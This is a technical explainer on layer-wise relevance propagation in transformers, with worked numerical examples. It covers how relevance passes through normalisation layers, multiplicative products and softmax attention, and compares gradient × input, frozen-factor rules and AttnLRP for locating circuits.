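# Layer-wise relevance propagation through attention, normalisation and gates in transformers, and its use in finding circuits

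## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute, and what must it pass through in a transformer?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a single output of a neural network, such as an image classifier's score for "rooster" or a language model's score for the next word, by dividing that score among the inputs. Each pixel or word receives a signed share, called its relevance. The division runs backward through the network one layer at a time, and its rules keep the total constant from layer to layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Other researchers extended it to recurrent networks and later to transformers, the architecture of today's large language models.

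The standard rules assume that a layer adds up weighted inputs. Transformers also contain softmax attention, layer normalisation and multiplicative gates, which multiply or divide one computed quantity by another. A backward pass that doesn't account for these operations can double relevance or destroy it. Such errors affect both heatmaps over words and the scores that the pass assigns to every internal component. Researchers use those scores to find which parts of a model produce a given behaviour.

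### The parts of a transformer

A text-generating decoder transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. Each block of the model in turn adds to the vector at every position, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, the model normalises the stream at the last position and takes its dot product with one learned vector per vocabulary entry. This gives the logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. LRP usually starts from one logit, or from the difference between two. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applies LRP to the difference between the logits for two forms of a verb, because grammar determines which earlier word LRP should identify as relevant.

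Each layer of the model has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. To compute its output at one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, and divides by the square root of the key's length. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives positive weights that add to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. For example, if the scores for two positions are 0 and 1.1, the weights are about 0.25 and 0.75, and values of 8 and 4 combine to about 5.

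The second block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. A plain MLP maps its input linearly to a wider vector, applies an activation function to each entry, and maps the result linearly back to the width of the stream. The entries of the wide vector are the neurons. The simplest activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and GELU is a smooth variant of it. A gated MLP, as in the Llama models, applies two linear maps to the same input, applies an activation function to one result, and multiplies the two results entry by entry before mapping the product back to the width of the stream.

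Most current designs normalise the stream before feeding it to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both then multiply by learned scales, and LayerNorm adds a learned offset. With the scales set to one, RMSNorm maps (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13).

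A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's heads, neurons and the connections between them that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Researchers usually test a component by activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in some detail, such as a name, record a head's output on one prompt, and insert it while the model processes the other. The change in the final output measures how much of the difference between the prompts passes through that head. As Arras and colleagues recount, interventions of this kind isolated subgraphs for naming the right person at the end of a sentence and for continuing a repeated sequence, but required a lot of manual work; automated search reduces the work but can still miss nodes that belong. Each patch also needs its own forward pass, and a large model has thousands of heads and far more neurons. LRP and gradient methods such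 as attribution patching are appealing because they score all components with one backward pass.

### Messages and conservation

The linear unit z = 2a − b outputs 4 when a = 3 and b = 2. It is natural to say that a contributed 6 and b contributed −2, which sum to 4. Samek, Arras and colleagues define relevance this way for linear models, as weight times input, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The derivatives alone would give 2 and −1, which are the same for every input and do not sum to the output.

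LRP is best known for conservation, the requirement that the shares sum to the score, but misleading shares can also meet this requirement. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. In the example above, a would get 3 and b would get 1. The total is still 4, but b now appears to have supported an output that it reduced. Bach and colleagues presented LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy.

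In a network with several layers, relevance travels in messages. Write R_j for the relevance of neuron j in some layer, and R_{i←j} for the part of it that goes down to neuron i in the layer below. Two conditions define the method:

- The messages leaving a neuron sum to its relevance: Σ_i R_{i←j} = R_j.
- A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages arriving at it: R_i = Σ_j R_{i←j}.

The messages between two layers add up to the upper layer's total relevance when grouped by sender, and to the lower layer's total relevance when grouped by receiver. Total relevance is therefore the same at every layer down to the input.

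What remains is to choose the messages. If neuron j computes z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij, the basic choice is to split its relevance in proportion to the terms of the sum:

R_{i←j} = (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so all of the output's relevance goes to the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, call this the identity rule.

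Adding a second layer shows how relevance is split and summed. The inputs are still a = 3 and b = 2, the hidden units are h = ReLU(2a − b) = 4 and g = ReLU(a + b) = 5, and the output is y = 3h − g = 7. Going backward, h receives 12 and g receives −5. The 12 splits in the ratio 6 to −2, which sends 18 to a and −6 to b. The −5 splits in the ratio 3 to 2, which sends −3 to a and −2 to b. In total, a receives 15 and b receives −8, which again sum to 7. A single share can be much larger than the output because positive and negative contributions cancel.

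### The epsilon-rule and the gamma-rule

Heavy cancellation is also where the basic rule becomes unstable. With a = 1 and b = 1.99, the unit z = 2a − b has the output 0.01. If it carries a relevance of 1, the rule sends 200 to a and −199 to b. Bach and colleagues therefore added a small stabiliser ε to the denominator, with the same sign as z_j:

R_{i←j} = x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

This is the epsilon-rule, the default for linear layers in language models. Setting ε = 0.01 in the example reduces the messages to 100 and −99.5, which sum to 0.5, so the stabiliser has absorbed half of the relevance. In practice ε is far smaller than typical activations and the loss is negligible, but a very large ε would absorb almost all of the relevance.

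The gamma-rule, which Samek and colleagues credit to a 2019 overview by Grégoire Montavon and others, favours positive contributions. It is meant to reduce the noise that builds up in deep networks when large positive and negative shares pass through many layers. The rule replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺ in both the numerator and the denominator, where w⁺ equals w if w is positive and zero otherwise. For z = 2a − b at a = 3 and b = 2, γ = 1 turns the weights 2 and −1 into 4 and −1. The terms become 12 and −2, so the relevance of 4 divides into 4.8 and −0.8 instead of 6 and −2. As γ grows, the split approaches 4 and 0.

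The simple form assumes that activations are never negative, which holds after a ReLU but not in a transformer's residual stream. In the same unit with a = −1 and b = −3, the terms are −2 and 3, and the output is 1. With γ = 1 the terms become −4 and 3, the denominator becomes −1, and the rule assigns 4 to a and −3 to b, although a lowered the output and b raised it. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a generalised version that puts the extra emphasis on products of weight and activation whose sign matches that of the neuron's output. Here it assigns −0.5 to a and 1.5 to b. Achtibat and colleagues found the noise pronounced in vision transformers and saw none in language models, so they kept the gamma-rule for images and used the epsilon-rule for text.

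### Biases and residual additions

A bias receives a share of the relevance like any other term. If z = 2a − b + 1, the output at a = 3 and b = 2 is 5, of which the inputs contribute 4 and the bias contributes 1. One can treat the bias as an extra neuron with activation one and leave its relevance there, which conserves the total relevance but means the input relevances no longer sum to the score. One can also divide the bias's share equally among the inputs, or omit the bias from the denominator. Arras and colleagues check the code by setting all biases to zero. The input relevances must then add up to the logit, and if they do not, the code has a mistake.

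Residual additions need no new rule. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, point out that a skip connection amounts to a matrix multiplication with an identity matrix appended. In each dimension of the stream, relevance therefore splits in proportion to the value already there and the value the block added. If the stream held 3, the block added −1, and the resulting 2 carries a relevance of 2, then a relevance of 3 stays on the stream and −1 passes back into the block. The relevance that reaches the block's input is then added to the relevance on the stream.

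### Gradient × input as a propagation rule

Gradient × input is a simpler method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In the two-layer example, the derivative of y is 3·2 − 1 = 5 with respect to a and 3·(−1) − 1 = −4 with respect to b. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 15 and −8, the same scores as LRP.

Without a stabiliser, LRP reduces to gradient × input on ReLU networks, as Hesse and colleagues and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) both note. The propagation coefficient c is a neuron's relevance divided by its activation. With the stabiliser at zero, the epsilon-rule reads c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j, which is the chain rule for a linear layer. An active ReLU outputs its input unchanged, so it leaves the coefficient unchanged, as it would a gradient, while an inactive ReLU has no relevance to pass. The two methods differ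 for smooth activations because the identity rule multiplies the coefficient by the ratio of output to input, whereas the gradient uses the slope. For GELU at an input of 1, the ratio is about 0.84 and the slope about 1.08.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, ran the comparison in the other direction and wrote gradient × input itself as a propagation rule. Let x_i be the inputs of any component, y_j its outputs, and f the score to explain. Define R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i and R(y_j) = y_j · ∂f/∂y_j, and substitute both into the chain rule:

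R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i) · (x_i / y_j) · R(y_j)

with 0/0 counting as 0. For a linear layer ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight, and the formula is the epsilon-rule with ε = 0. The gain is that the formula applies to any differentiable component, so one can ask of each in turn whether the relevance below it equals the relevance above it. If every component passes, the whole network conserves. If the total is wrong, the faulty component can be found and given a better rule while the others stay as they are.

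### A test by scaling

There is a quick way to predict the answer for many components without working through the derivatives. Suppose that multiplying all the inputs of a function by a positive number t multiplies its output by t^k. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree k. Differentiating both sides of f(tx) = t^k f(x) with respect to t, and setting t = 1, gives Euler's theorem, which *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies to ReLU networks without biases:

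Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k · f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient × input scores. The same relation holds for a single component inside a larger network. If each output y_j has degree k in the component's inputs, then summing the propagation rule over i gives Σ_i R(x_i) = k · Σ_j R(y_j), regardless of the layers above the component, so gradient × input multiplies the total relevance by k as it passes back through the component.

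| Operation | Effect of scaling all inputs by t | k | Total relevance below the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer without bias, residual addition | output × t | 1 | unchanged |
| ReLU | output × t | 1 | unchanged |
| Product of two inputs | output × t² | 2 | doubled |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm, without offset or stabiliser | output unchanged | 0 | zero |
| Softmax | no fixed power of t | none | no fixed multiple |

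A stack of linear and ReLU layers without biases therefore conserves relevance from output to input, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves. With a bias, the output no longer scales in proportion to the input, because the bias stays fixed, and the relevance missing from the input total is the bias's contribution.

For the product y = ab with a = 3 and b = 2, the derivative is 2 with respect to a and 3 with respect to b. Multiplying each input by its derivative gives both a score of 6, so the total is 12 for an output of 6. In a transformer, this error does not scale all relevance equally. Suppose 5 units of relevance bypass a block through the residual stream and 3 enter the block, where a product doubles them. The total below the block is then 11 instead of 8, and the extra 3 units go only to inputs that affected the output through the product. This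 can change the ranking of inputs.

The failure is more severe for normalisation. RMSNorm sends (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same output, so k is 0 and the scores sum to zero. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) proves this for LayerNorm and RMSNorm in the limit where the small constant under the square root goes to zero. Attention combines a product with a softmax, so no single k describes it and its error depends on the input.

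When k is at least 1, gradient × input can be corrected by dividing it by k. Hesse and colleagues proved that, for a function of degree k, the result equals integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the straight path from a zero input to the actual one and whose shares do sum to the score. The correction needs only one gradient evaluation, whereas integrated gradients normally takes about 20 to 300. For a product of two factors, k is 2, so each factor gets half of the relevance. AttnLRP uses the same rule, which Achtibat and colleagues derive from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. The correction doesn't work for normalisation, where k is 0, because it would mean dividing zero by zero.

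### Freezing

Freezing one of the computed factors restores conservation for both normalisation and products. The frozen factor is treated as a constant during the backward pass, and the forward pass is unchanged. In RMSNorm the frozen factor is the divisor, so each entry of the output is its input times a fixed number, which is a linear operation with k = 1. In attention, freezing the softmax weights leaves a weighted sum of the values, which is also linear. The basic rule for linear layers therefore applies in both cases.

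Ali and colleagues proposed both changes and observed that neither needs special LRP code. Implementing them only requires marking the frozen factors with the "detach" command, which deep-learning libraries provide for blocking gradients, and then computing ordinary gradient × input on the modified model. The model's predictions do not change, and the backward pass is no slower and usually faster, because there is less to differentiate.

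However, freezing a factor gives a score of zero to everything that influenced the output only through that factor. With frozen attention weights, a query vector gets no relevance, even if it was the reason a head gave its weight to one word and ignored another. If a is 3 and b is 2, freezing b in their product gives all 6 units of relevance to a, freezing a gives them all to b, and the half rule gives 3 to each. All three splits sum to 6, so we can't use conservation to choose among them.

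## Why does layer normalisation destroy relevance, and which rule repairs it?

By the scaling test, gradient × input should lose all relevance at a normalisation layer. In practice a little remains, because layers add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues calculated how much remains.

### How much relevance survives

Let x be the vector of N features at one token position. Leaving aside LayerNorm's learned scale and offset, write x̃_i = x_i − mean(x) for the centred features and s = √(ε + Var) for the divisor, where Var is the average of the squared x̃_i. Centring is linear and conserves relevance, so the loss must come from the division. Changing one centred feature x̃_i affects its own output directly and affects every output through s:

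∂y_j/∂x̃_i = δ_ij / s − x̃_i x̃_j / (N s³)

Here δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by x̃_i and summing over i gives y_j from the direct effect, minus y_j · Var/s² from the effect on the divisor. Every output shrinks by the same factor, so the totals obey

Σ_i R(x_i) = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · Σ_j R(y_j)

The factor in brackets equals ε/(ε + Var). With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, one millionth of the relevance survives. (Achtibat and colleagues put the loss at 99% for these values, which understates it.)

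Ali and colleagues are imprecise about what the mean and variance run over. They describe the activations of a "channel", possibly across a minibatch, which fits batch normalisation better, and they call N the number of tokens. In a transformer, both statistics run over the features of a single token, as in the definition given in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). The algebra is the same either way, but the distinction matters for heatmaps over words, because a transformer's normalisation layer cannot move relevance from one word to another, so the collapse happens inside each token. Suppose a word influences the output only through the first attention block. That block receives the word's vector through a normalisation layer, so the word's feature scores sum to almost zero, however much the prediction depends on the word.

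RMSNorm skips the centring, so it gives a simpler example. For x = (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.536 and the outputs are 0.849 and 1.131. If the first output is the score to explain, its derivative is 0.181 with respect to the 3 and −0.136 with respect to the 4, because a larger second feature increases the divisor. Gradient × input therefore assigns +0.543 and −0.543. These are correct as local sensitivities, but they sum to 0, so they do not divide the score of 0.849 between the inputs. Treating the denominator as a constant turns the first output into 3 × 0.283, and the inputs then receive 0.849 and 0.

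### The LN-rule

For LayerNorm, freezing 1/s leaves the centring in place. Each output is then a weighted sum of all the features, with weight (1 − 1/N)/s on its own feature and −1/(N s) on each of the others. Ali and colleagues apply the basic rule for linear layers to this sum and call the result the LN-rule:

R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i (δ_ij − 1/N) / Σ_k x_k (δ_kj − 1/N) ] · R(y_j)

The factor 1/s appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

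For x = (1, 2, 6), the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 2.16, and the third output is 3/2.16 = 1.389. The three features contribute −0.154, −0.309 and 1.852 to that output, in order. The third feature's share exceeds the whole output, and the other two shares are small and negative because those features raise the mean that the layer subtracts.

The learned scale and offset come after the division. The scale multiplies each feature by a fixed number and passes relevance through unchanged, while the offset keeps a share of the relevance, as any other bias does. Baroni and colleagues point out that the centring, scale and offset can be folded into the neighbouring linear layers without changing what the model computes, so only the division requires a choice of rule.

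In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues split layer normalisation in the same way. They apply the epsilon-rule to the centring, scale and offset, and the identity rule to the division, so each normalised feature returns all its relevance to the feature it came from. Apart from the stabiliser, this is the LN-rule. Extending the identity rule to the centring would give the 6 in the example a relevance of exactly 1.389 and the other features none. The token's total relevance would be the same, but the layers below would receive it through different features.

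Ali and colleagues checked conservation on a sentiment classifier and a digit classifier by comparing each output score with the sum of the input relevance scores. When they froze both the attention weights and the layer-normalisation denominators, the two nearly matched, and they attribute the small remaining gaps to bias terms. On the digit classifier, gradient × input gave sums that were almost anticorrelated with the output.

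They also tested the two repairs separately. Starting from a sentence of placeholder tokens, they restored the real tokens in order of relevance and measured the average probability of the correct class, where higher is better. On the movie-review dataset SST-2, gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the denominators to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908. Freezing the denominators helped more than freezing the attention weights on all nine datasets. These were small classifiers from 2022, but researchers still use the same repair. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in a diffusion model, freezes only the denominator in LayerNorm, again because mean subtraction is already linear.

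### Does a Taylor expansion justify the identity rule?

Achtibat and colleagues regard freezing the denominator as a heuristic and set out to derive it. In Proposition 3.4, they consider only the division, f_j(x) = x_j / g(x), where g is the denominator, and approximate it linearly around the point where all features are zero. The derivative of f_j with respect to any other feature contains x_j as a factor, so it is zero at that point. This leaves x_j times the slope 1/g(0), plus a remainder for the approximation error. They treat x_j as the only input, add the remainder to its share, and conclude that x_j receives all of the relevance.

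The expansion contributes little, as a numerical example shows. With ε = 10⁻⁶ under the square root, g(0) is 0.001. For x = (3, 4), the linear term for the first output is 3,000, while the actual output is 0.849, so the remainder is about −2,999.15. That remainder contains the true denominator and therefore depends on the 4 as well as the 3. Assigning all of it to the 3 amounts to freezing the denominator. If the two features shared it equally, they would receive about 1,500.4 and −1,499.6, which also sum to 0.849. The proposition also allows dropping the remainder, but then only the 3 has a term left, so it receives all the relevance by default.

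So the derivation restates the rule. A better argument for the rule is its numerical stability. A feature that is zero stays zero after the division, receives no relevance from above, and passes none down, so the ratio of relevance to activation never diverges. Achtibat and colleagues also cite their benchmark results as evidence that the simplification is faithful. However, CP-LRP, the closest competitor in that benchmark, treats the division in the same way, so comparing the two methods does not test this rule.

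### Expanding at the actual input

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used LRP to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. For LayerNorm, they took the slopes at the actual input instead of at zero. Achtibat and colleagues describe the method as spreading the remainder, the part of the output that the slopes don't account for, evenly over the inputs. In the running example, the slopes contribute 0.543 and −0.543, which cancel, so the remainder is the whole output of 0.849. Adding half of it to each feature's contribution gives scores of 0.967 and −0.119.

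| Treatment of the first output for x = (3, 4) | Score of the 3 | Score of the 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Frozen denominator | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
| Slopes at the actual input, remainder shared equally | 0.967 | −0.119 | 0.849 |
| Slopes at zero, remainder shared equally | 1,500.4 | −1,499.6 | 0.849 |
| Drop in the output when that feature is set to zero | 0.849 | −0.566 | – |

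Equal sharing at the actual input conserves the total and still records that the 4 lowered the output, but it can produce very large relevances in the layer below when a feature is zero. For x = (5, 0), the first output is 1.414, both slope terms are zero, and each feature receives 0.707. Suppose the layer below computed the zero as 2a − b, with a = 1 and b = 2. The epsilon-rule then divides 0.707 in proportion to 2 and −2, whose sum is zero, so only the stabiliser is left in the denominator. With a stabiliser of 10⁻⁶, a receives about 1.4 million and b about −1.4 million.

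This objection applies only partly to the method Voita and colleagues published. Their formula splits equally only the layer's output at zero input, which is zero for the bare division, and then keeps only the positive terms. For x = (3, 4), the 3 gets all the relevance, as it does with a frozen denominator. If the first feature is −3 instead, the two terms swap signs and the 4 gets all the relevance, which is hard to defend. When the layer has a learned offset, the formula does share some relevance equally, so a zero feature can still receive some. The next layer down then divides by the sum of its positive terms, which is 2 rather than 0 in the example, so relevance explodes only if that layer uses the epsilon-rule instead. Achtibat and colleagues left the method out of their benchmark because preliminary runs were numerically unstable, but the exploding heatmaps they show come from the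 softmax.

Older work gives some evidence for assigning relevance to features that enter only through the denominator. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, studied image networks that divide each neuron's activation by a function of its neighbours' squared activations. They compared a rule that treats the denominator as constant with a Taylor rule that gives the neighbours relevance of the opposite sign for suppressing the neuron. To test the heatmaps, they replaced pixels with noise, most relevant first, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's score, where a lower area means a better heatmap. With the epsilon-rule in the other layers, the Taylor rule scored 35.47 on CIFAR-10 and the constant-denominator rule scored 37.10. On two larger image collections, the Taylor rule did clearly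 better with small stabilisers but worse with a very large one.

The result doesn't transfer easily to transformers. The Taylor rule compares the actual output with the output when only the neuron itself is active. In an RMSNorm over 4,096 features, a single active feature always produces an output of ±64, where 64 is the square root of the width, whatever the feature's size. For a typical output of 1, the suppressing features together contribute about −1. Sharing relevance in the ratio 64 to −1 gives nearly all of it to the feature's own input, almost as freezing does.

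### What a frozen denominator leaves out

The last row of the table shows the drawback of freezing. Setting the 3 to zero lowers the output by 0.849, which is exactly its frozen score. Setting the 4 to zero raises the output by 0.566, to 1.414, but its frozen score is 0. Gradient × input is close for the 4, at −0.543, but underestimates the 3. Freezing likewise omits any effect that an attention head or neuron has on the prediction by making the residual stream longer or shorter.

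*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that freezing the denominator is an advantage. When a researcher removes one component, the residual stream vector gets shorter and the next normalisation layer amplifies everything that remains. This partly compensates for the removal, so an ordinary gradient, which includes the compensation, underestimates the component's contribution. Freezing the denominator measures the contribution before compensation, which is a reasonable quantity to want but differs from the effect of removing the component.

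Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the denominator at the final normalisation layer of GPT-2 Small. For each attention head, they subtracted its output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They then compared this change with the estimate that keeps the original denominator. Over 1,000 sequences, the estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. They measured only one layer, whereas an LRP pass freezes every normalisation layer, so the errors of a whole pass may differ in size.

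Some neurons affect the output mainly through LayerNorm's denominator. Confidence neurons, in the last MLP, have large output weights but change all logits by about the same amount, so they have little direct effect on which token ranks highest. They increase the norm of the residual stream, and the final normalisation then shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the model less certain. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. An LRP pass that starts from the difference between two logits and freezes the final denominator would give these neurons almost no relevance.

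The omitted effect is smaller for other components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which contribute more after researchers disable the heads that normally do a job. Holding the normalisation denominators at their original values in the forward pass preserved 81% of this growth in the known backup heads, so about a fifth depended on the changed normalisation. The changing denominators mostly added noise when distinguishing these heads from others, and holding them fixed raised the detection score from 0.941 to 0.983 (1 is perfect).

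Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, replacing each token's divisor with a fixed average and fine-tuning one layer at a time. On text filtered to resemble the fine-tuning data, the loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model, so next-word prediction hardly needs a divisor that varies with the input. But the new models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Treating the divisor as fixed is therefore a poor choice for explaining how sure a model is, even where it works well for explaining which word the model prefers.

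## How should relevance pass through softmax attention?

In a normalisation layer, the backward pass freezes one divisor per token. An attention head has many such factors, its attention weights, and they matter more because they determine which tokens the head takes information from. The head computes these weights from its queries and keys, so a rule for attention has to specify how much of the output's relevance goes to the values and how much to the query-key scores.

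A head with two positions and one feature is enough to compare the rules. The scores (the scaled dot products of the query with each key) are ln 3, about 1.099, and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 2 and −2, so the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is the relevance to distribute. If the two scores were equal, the head would average its values and output 0. It would also output 0 if both values were zero, so the output depends on both the scores and the values.

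### The covariance term

The derivative of the output with respect to a value is that value's weight, so gradient × input assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the values, which already sum to the output of 1. The derivative with respect to a score is p_i(v_i − o), where p_i is the weight, v_i the value and o the output. This is 0.75 for the first score and −0.75 for the second. Multiplying these by the scores adds 0.824 and 0, which brings the total to 1.824.

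The extra 0.824 is the covariance between scores and values, computed with the attention weights as probabilities. Ali and colleagues derive the general formula in their Proposition 3.1. Let x_i be the token vectors that supply keys and values, x′_j the vectors that supply the queries, y_j the head's outputs, and z_ij the scores. Then

Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(z_ij, x_i)ᵀ ∂f/∂y_j

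where Cov_j is the covariance over positions i under the weights for output j. (The formula leaves out the value matrix, which is an ordinary linear layer.) The factor 2 appears because a score is the product of a query and a key, and gradient × input credits the covariance once to each. In the example, going on from the scores to the query and keys raises the total from 1.824 to 2.648.

Ali and colleagues state the proposition for centred inputs, meaning that the attention-weighted means of the scores and of the token vectors are both zero. Taken literally, this assumption makes the head's output zero, because the output is the attention-weighted mean of the token vectors. But the formula holds without this assumption, because each of the two correction terms in the general version in their appendix equals the covariance whether or not the inputs are centred.

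The covariance is positive when the head gives higher scores to tokens whose values raise the explained output, and negative when it gives them lower scores. With values of 2 and 1 and the same scores, the output is 1.75 and gradient × input totals 1.956. Swapping the two scores lowers the output to 1.25 and the total to 1.044. Gradient × input therefore overstates the relevance of one head and understates that of the other, and the heatmap mixes both errors with the correctly scaled relevance on the residual stream.

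### Sending everything through the values

Ali and colleagues remove the covariance term by freezing the weights p_ij, so that the basic rule for linear layers applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i p_ij / Σ_k x_k p_kj ] · R(y_j)

They call this the AH-rule, for attention head, and note that researchers had earlier used and justified the same treatment for the gates of LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. In the example, the values get 1.5 and −0.5, which total 1, and the scores get nothing.

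Because keys and values come from the same token vectors, every attended token still receives relevance under frozen attention, so a heatmap can look complete even though the route through queries and keys is missing. For example, a head may continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. Frozen attention credits the copied word but gives zero relevance to the head's query, which carries the current word and makes the match possible. Achtibat and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to explain the query and key matrices and makes the remaining relevances less faithful. In the two-position head, the rule credits the values with an output of 1, which they would not produce under equal attention.

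### Splitting each weight from its value

AttnLRP instead sends relevance to the weights as well. Write A_ji for the weight that position j gives to position i, V_ip for feature p of the value at i, and O_jp = Σ_i A_ji V_ip for the output. The rule first divides the relevance of O_jp among the terms of the sum with the epsilon-rule, which gives 1.5 and −0.5 in the example. Each term is a product of two numbers, and the half rule divides its relevance equally between them. Proposition 3.3 of Achtibat and colleagues combines the two steps:

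R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε)

The rule for V_ip is the same, except that the sum runs over the output positions j. In the example, the weights receive 0.75 and −0.25, and the values receive the same amounts.

Proposition 3.2 justifies the equal split for a product of any number of factors in two ways. The first is a Taylor expansion at the actual input. For 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, each factor multiplied by its derivative gives 1.5, so the two terms sum to 3 and leave a remainder of −1.5. Adding half the remainder to each term gives each factor 0.75. Dropping the remainder and rescaling the terms to sum to 1.5 gives the same result.

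The second justification uses Shapley values. Both factors start at zero and are set to their actual values one at a time. Setting the first adds nothing, because the product is still zero, and setting the second adds the whole 1.5. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each factor 0.75.

This argument depends on zero being the right starting point, which is doubtful for an attention weight. The weights in a row sum to one, so they can't all be zero, and if the scores had no effect, each of two positions would get a weight of 0.5. Starting the weights from 0.5 and the values from zero, the same calculation gives the weights 0.25 and 0.25 and the values 1.25 and −0.75. The second weight changes sign because, relative to 0.5, the head helped the output by reducing attention to a harmful value, whereas relative to zero it hurt the output by giving that value any attention. Both starting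 points split the total evenly between weights and values here, but they give different results for individual positions. The half rule is thus the Shapley answer for a zero baseline, which ignores the sum-to-one constraint that distinguishes attention weights from other factors.

### Passing the weights' half through the softmax

The weights' relevance must now reach the scores. Achtibat and colleagues expand the softmax around the actual scores. Raising score z_i changes weight p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and every other weight p_j at the rate −p_i p_j. Applying these slopes and summing the messages gives their Proposition 3.1:

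R(z_i) = z_i · ( R(p_i) − p_i Σ_j R(p_j) )

In the example, the weights' relevances of 0.75 and −0.25 sum to 0.5. The first score receives 1.099 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.412. Half of this comes from each weight, because the higher first score both raised the weight on the helpful value and lowered the weight on the harmful one. The second score is zero, so it receives nothing.

Of the 0.5 relevance that enters the softmax, 0.412 leaves it. The slopes at the actual scores don't fully reproduce the softmax's outputs, so AttnLRP assigns the remaining 0.088 to a bias term, where it stays. The values and scores together hold 0.912, so the total reaches 1 only if the bias is included. Achtibat and colleagues regard the bias's relevance as preserved because the original LRP paper treated biases as extra neurons. But unlike a linear layer's bias, this one is not a parameter, so a tester can't set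 it to zero to check the code.

| Method | Values | Scores | Softmax bias | Sum of values and scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.824, 0 | – | 1.824 |
| Frozen attention | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 | – | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.412, 0 | 0.088 | 0.912 |

Every AttnLRP entry in the table is half the gradient × input entry above it, because an expansion at the actual input uses the ordinary gradient and the only other change is the factor of one half from the product. Software can therefore run AttnLRP as gradient × input with a modified backward pass, and LXT's *Quickstart*, the tutorial for the method's code library, describes that version as identical to the original rules. The covariance term also remains, so the scores' relevance is half the covariance, and the softmax bias is half the difference between the head's output and the covariance.

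The last step passes relevance from the scores to the queries and keys. Each score is a sum of products, so AttnLRP applies the epsilon-rule and the half rule again. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) writes out this step and notes that the queries receive as much relevance in total as the keys. If the query in the example is 1 and the keys are 1.099 and 0, the query gets 0.206 and the keys get 0.206 and 0.

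### How much relevance the softmax bias absorbs

Ali and colleagues argue that a linear approximation used for relevance should have no bias. Achtibat and colleagues agree for functions that output zero when their input is zero, such as products and RMSNorm. They make an exception for the softmax because it turns N scores of zero into weights of 1/N, which they treat as a built-in bias.

In the example, equal weights would give an output of 0, so the default contributes nothing to the 0.088, which is entirely the error of the linear approximation. The default does contribute when both values contain a common constant. Adding 3 to each value makes them 5 and 1, and raises the output from 1 to 4. AttnLRP now sends 2 to the weights. The scores still receive 0.412, so the bias holds the remaining 1.588. Of this, 1.5 is half the output under equal attention, and 0.088 is the same approximation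 error as before.

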